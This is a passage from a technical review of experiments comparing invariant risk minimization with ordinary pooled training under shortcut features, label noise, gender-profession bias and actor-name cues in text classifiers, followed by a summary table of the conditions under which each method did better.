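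| Selection | 54.4% | 72.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

When the shortcut was completely reversed, IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by 32.5 points on average. When the shortcut worked as in training, IRM lost in all nine, by 5.2 points on average. If every new environment either resembled the training ones or completely reversed the shortcut, IRM would have the higher average accuracy when more than about one in seven reversed it. But anyone who chose between the methods by accuracy in the training environments would have picked ERM every time.

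Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the two training environments. When there was no difference, IRM behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start rejecting the shortcut, and larger differences tended to help more. Two environments may be enough here because each test has only one deliberate shortcut. In the linear model that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features.

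In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues increased the label noise while leaving the shortcut unchanged. As the noise increased, ERM relied more on the shortcut and its test accuracy fell sharply, but IRM's accuracy changed little.

A simplified calculation shows why ERM is so sensitive to label noise. Suppose there are two classes, the text fully reveals the original label, and the inserted word matches the noisy label 80% of the time on average. The best rule for the pooled data weights each clue by the log-odds that it matches the noisy label. With 10% label noise, the text gets about 1.6 times the weight of the inserted word. With 20% noise the weights are equal, and with 40% noise the text gets only 0.29 times the weight. With no noise, the text determines the label and the word adds no information, so ERM and IRM share the same optimum, as in the covariate-shift version of Colored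 MNIST. IRM can therefore help most when the labels are noisy.

The selection results also fit this explanation. A news article's topic is almost always clear from its text, so selecting articles by topic and another visible feature should barely change p(y | x). IRM's gain on the news articles was 8 points, the smallest of the three selection tests.

### More natural shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues also used the natural association between gender and profession in online biographies. They paired professions with different gender balances and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual association in 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other. They reversed the association for testing and added 25% label noise. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM.

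The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text gives fewer other clues. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. But IRM did not always remove the shortcut. Accuracy for attorneys and paralegals rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still below chance. The test uses real gender clues, but the environments and the reversal are artificial.

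IRM's advantage was smaller in a test that used actors' names in film reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues added Morgan Freeman's name mainly to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mainly to negative ones. The name matched the sentiment 100% of the time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
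| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty made accuracy much more even but lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A penalty one tenth as large raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but left the model more sensitive to misleading names than the strong penalty did. The model may have learned useful associations with the names during pretraining, so suppressing the names could also remove some information about sentiment.

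Evidence from natural environments is weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues cite work by Dranker and colleagues (2021) on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM gave little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias. Real data sources may differ in many ways without showing which shortcut is unreliable.

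### Large pretrained models and model selection

These results do not show how the methods perform on large pretrained models. DistilBERT and ResNet-18 are small by current standards, and Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully fine-tuned language models for future work. They warn that larger models may satisfy IRM's penalty without generalising better. In the comparison of frozen image features described earlier, an ordinary pooled head on the largest CLIP model was already so accurate that it left little room for improvement. However, that result provides little evidence about shifts that reverse a correlation.

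A good way to choose models without labels from the new environment would help with any training method. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) tried to rank saved versions of an image classifier by how their features are arranged. Their measure of how tangled each class is had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on shifted images. Simpler measures did as well or better, including the average size of the features (−0.91). But the shifted images were either corrupted images or new photographs of the same classes, so the method still needs testing on shifts that make a correlation learned in training misleading.

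### Which conditions held in each comparison

In theory, IRM should help most when the environment cannot be inferred from the input, p(y | x) changes, and the stable features overlap between environments. The table shows what is known about these conditions.

| Comparison | Environment readable from the input? | Did p(y given x) change? | Did supports overlap? | Better in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
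| PACS and VLCS | Likely, but not measured | Not measured | Not measured | ERM and IRMv1 about equal |
| 16 tabular tasks | Not measured | For some single features; not measured for whole inputs | Not measured | All features |
| Coloured digits and clothing | No, by design | Yes | Yes, by design | IRM |
| Shortcuts in text | Mostly not, by design | Yes, though perhaps barely for selected news articles | Yes for the shortcuts; not measured for whole texts | IRM |
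| Gender and profession | Mostly not, by design | Yes | Yes for gender and profession; not measured for whole texts | IRM |
| Actors' names | Only slightly | Yes | Yes for names and sentiment; not measured for whole texts | Depends on the penalty |

IRM's large gains all come from tests where researchers set up conditions that favour it. Molecular datasets are closer to the opposite conditions, because a program can always identify a molecule's scaffold. In QM9, IRM did not improve on ERM for most properties.

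The missing entries make the results on the real benchmarks hard to interpret. If ERM and IRM perform equally well, this could be because p(y | x) is stable, the environment can be identified from the input, or the training environments don't reveal the unstable feature. Researchers could narrow this down by training a classifier to identify the environment from the input, and by checking whether a flexible model predicts labels better when it is also given the environment's name. Neither test needs labels from the new environment, but checking for overlap would require at least some of its inputs.
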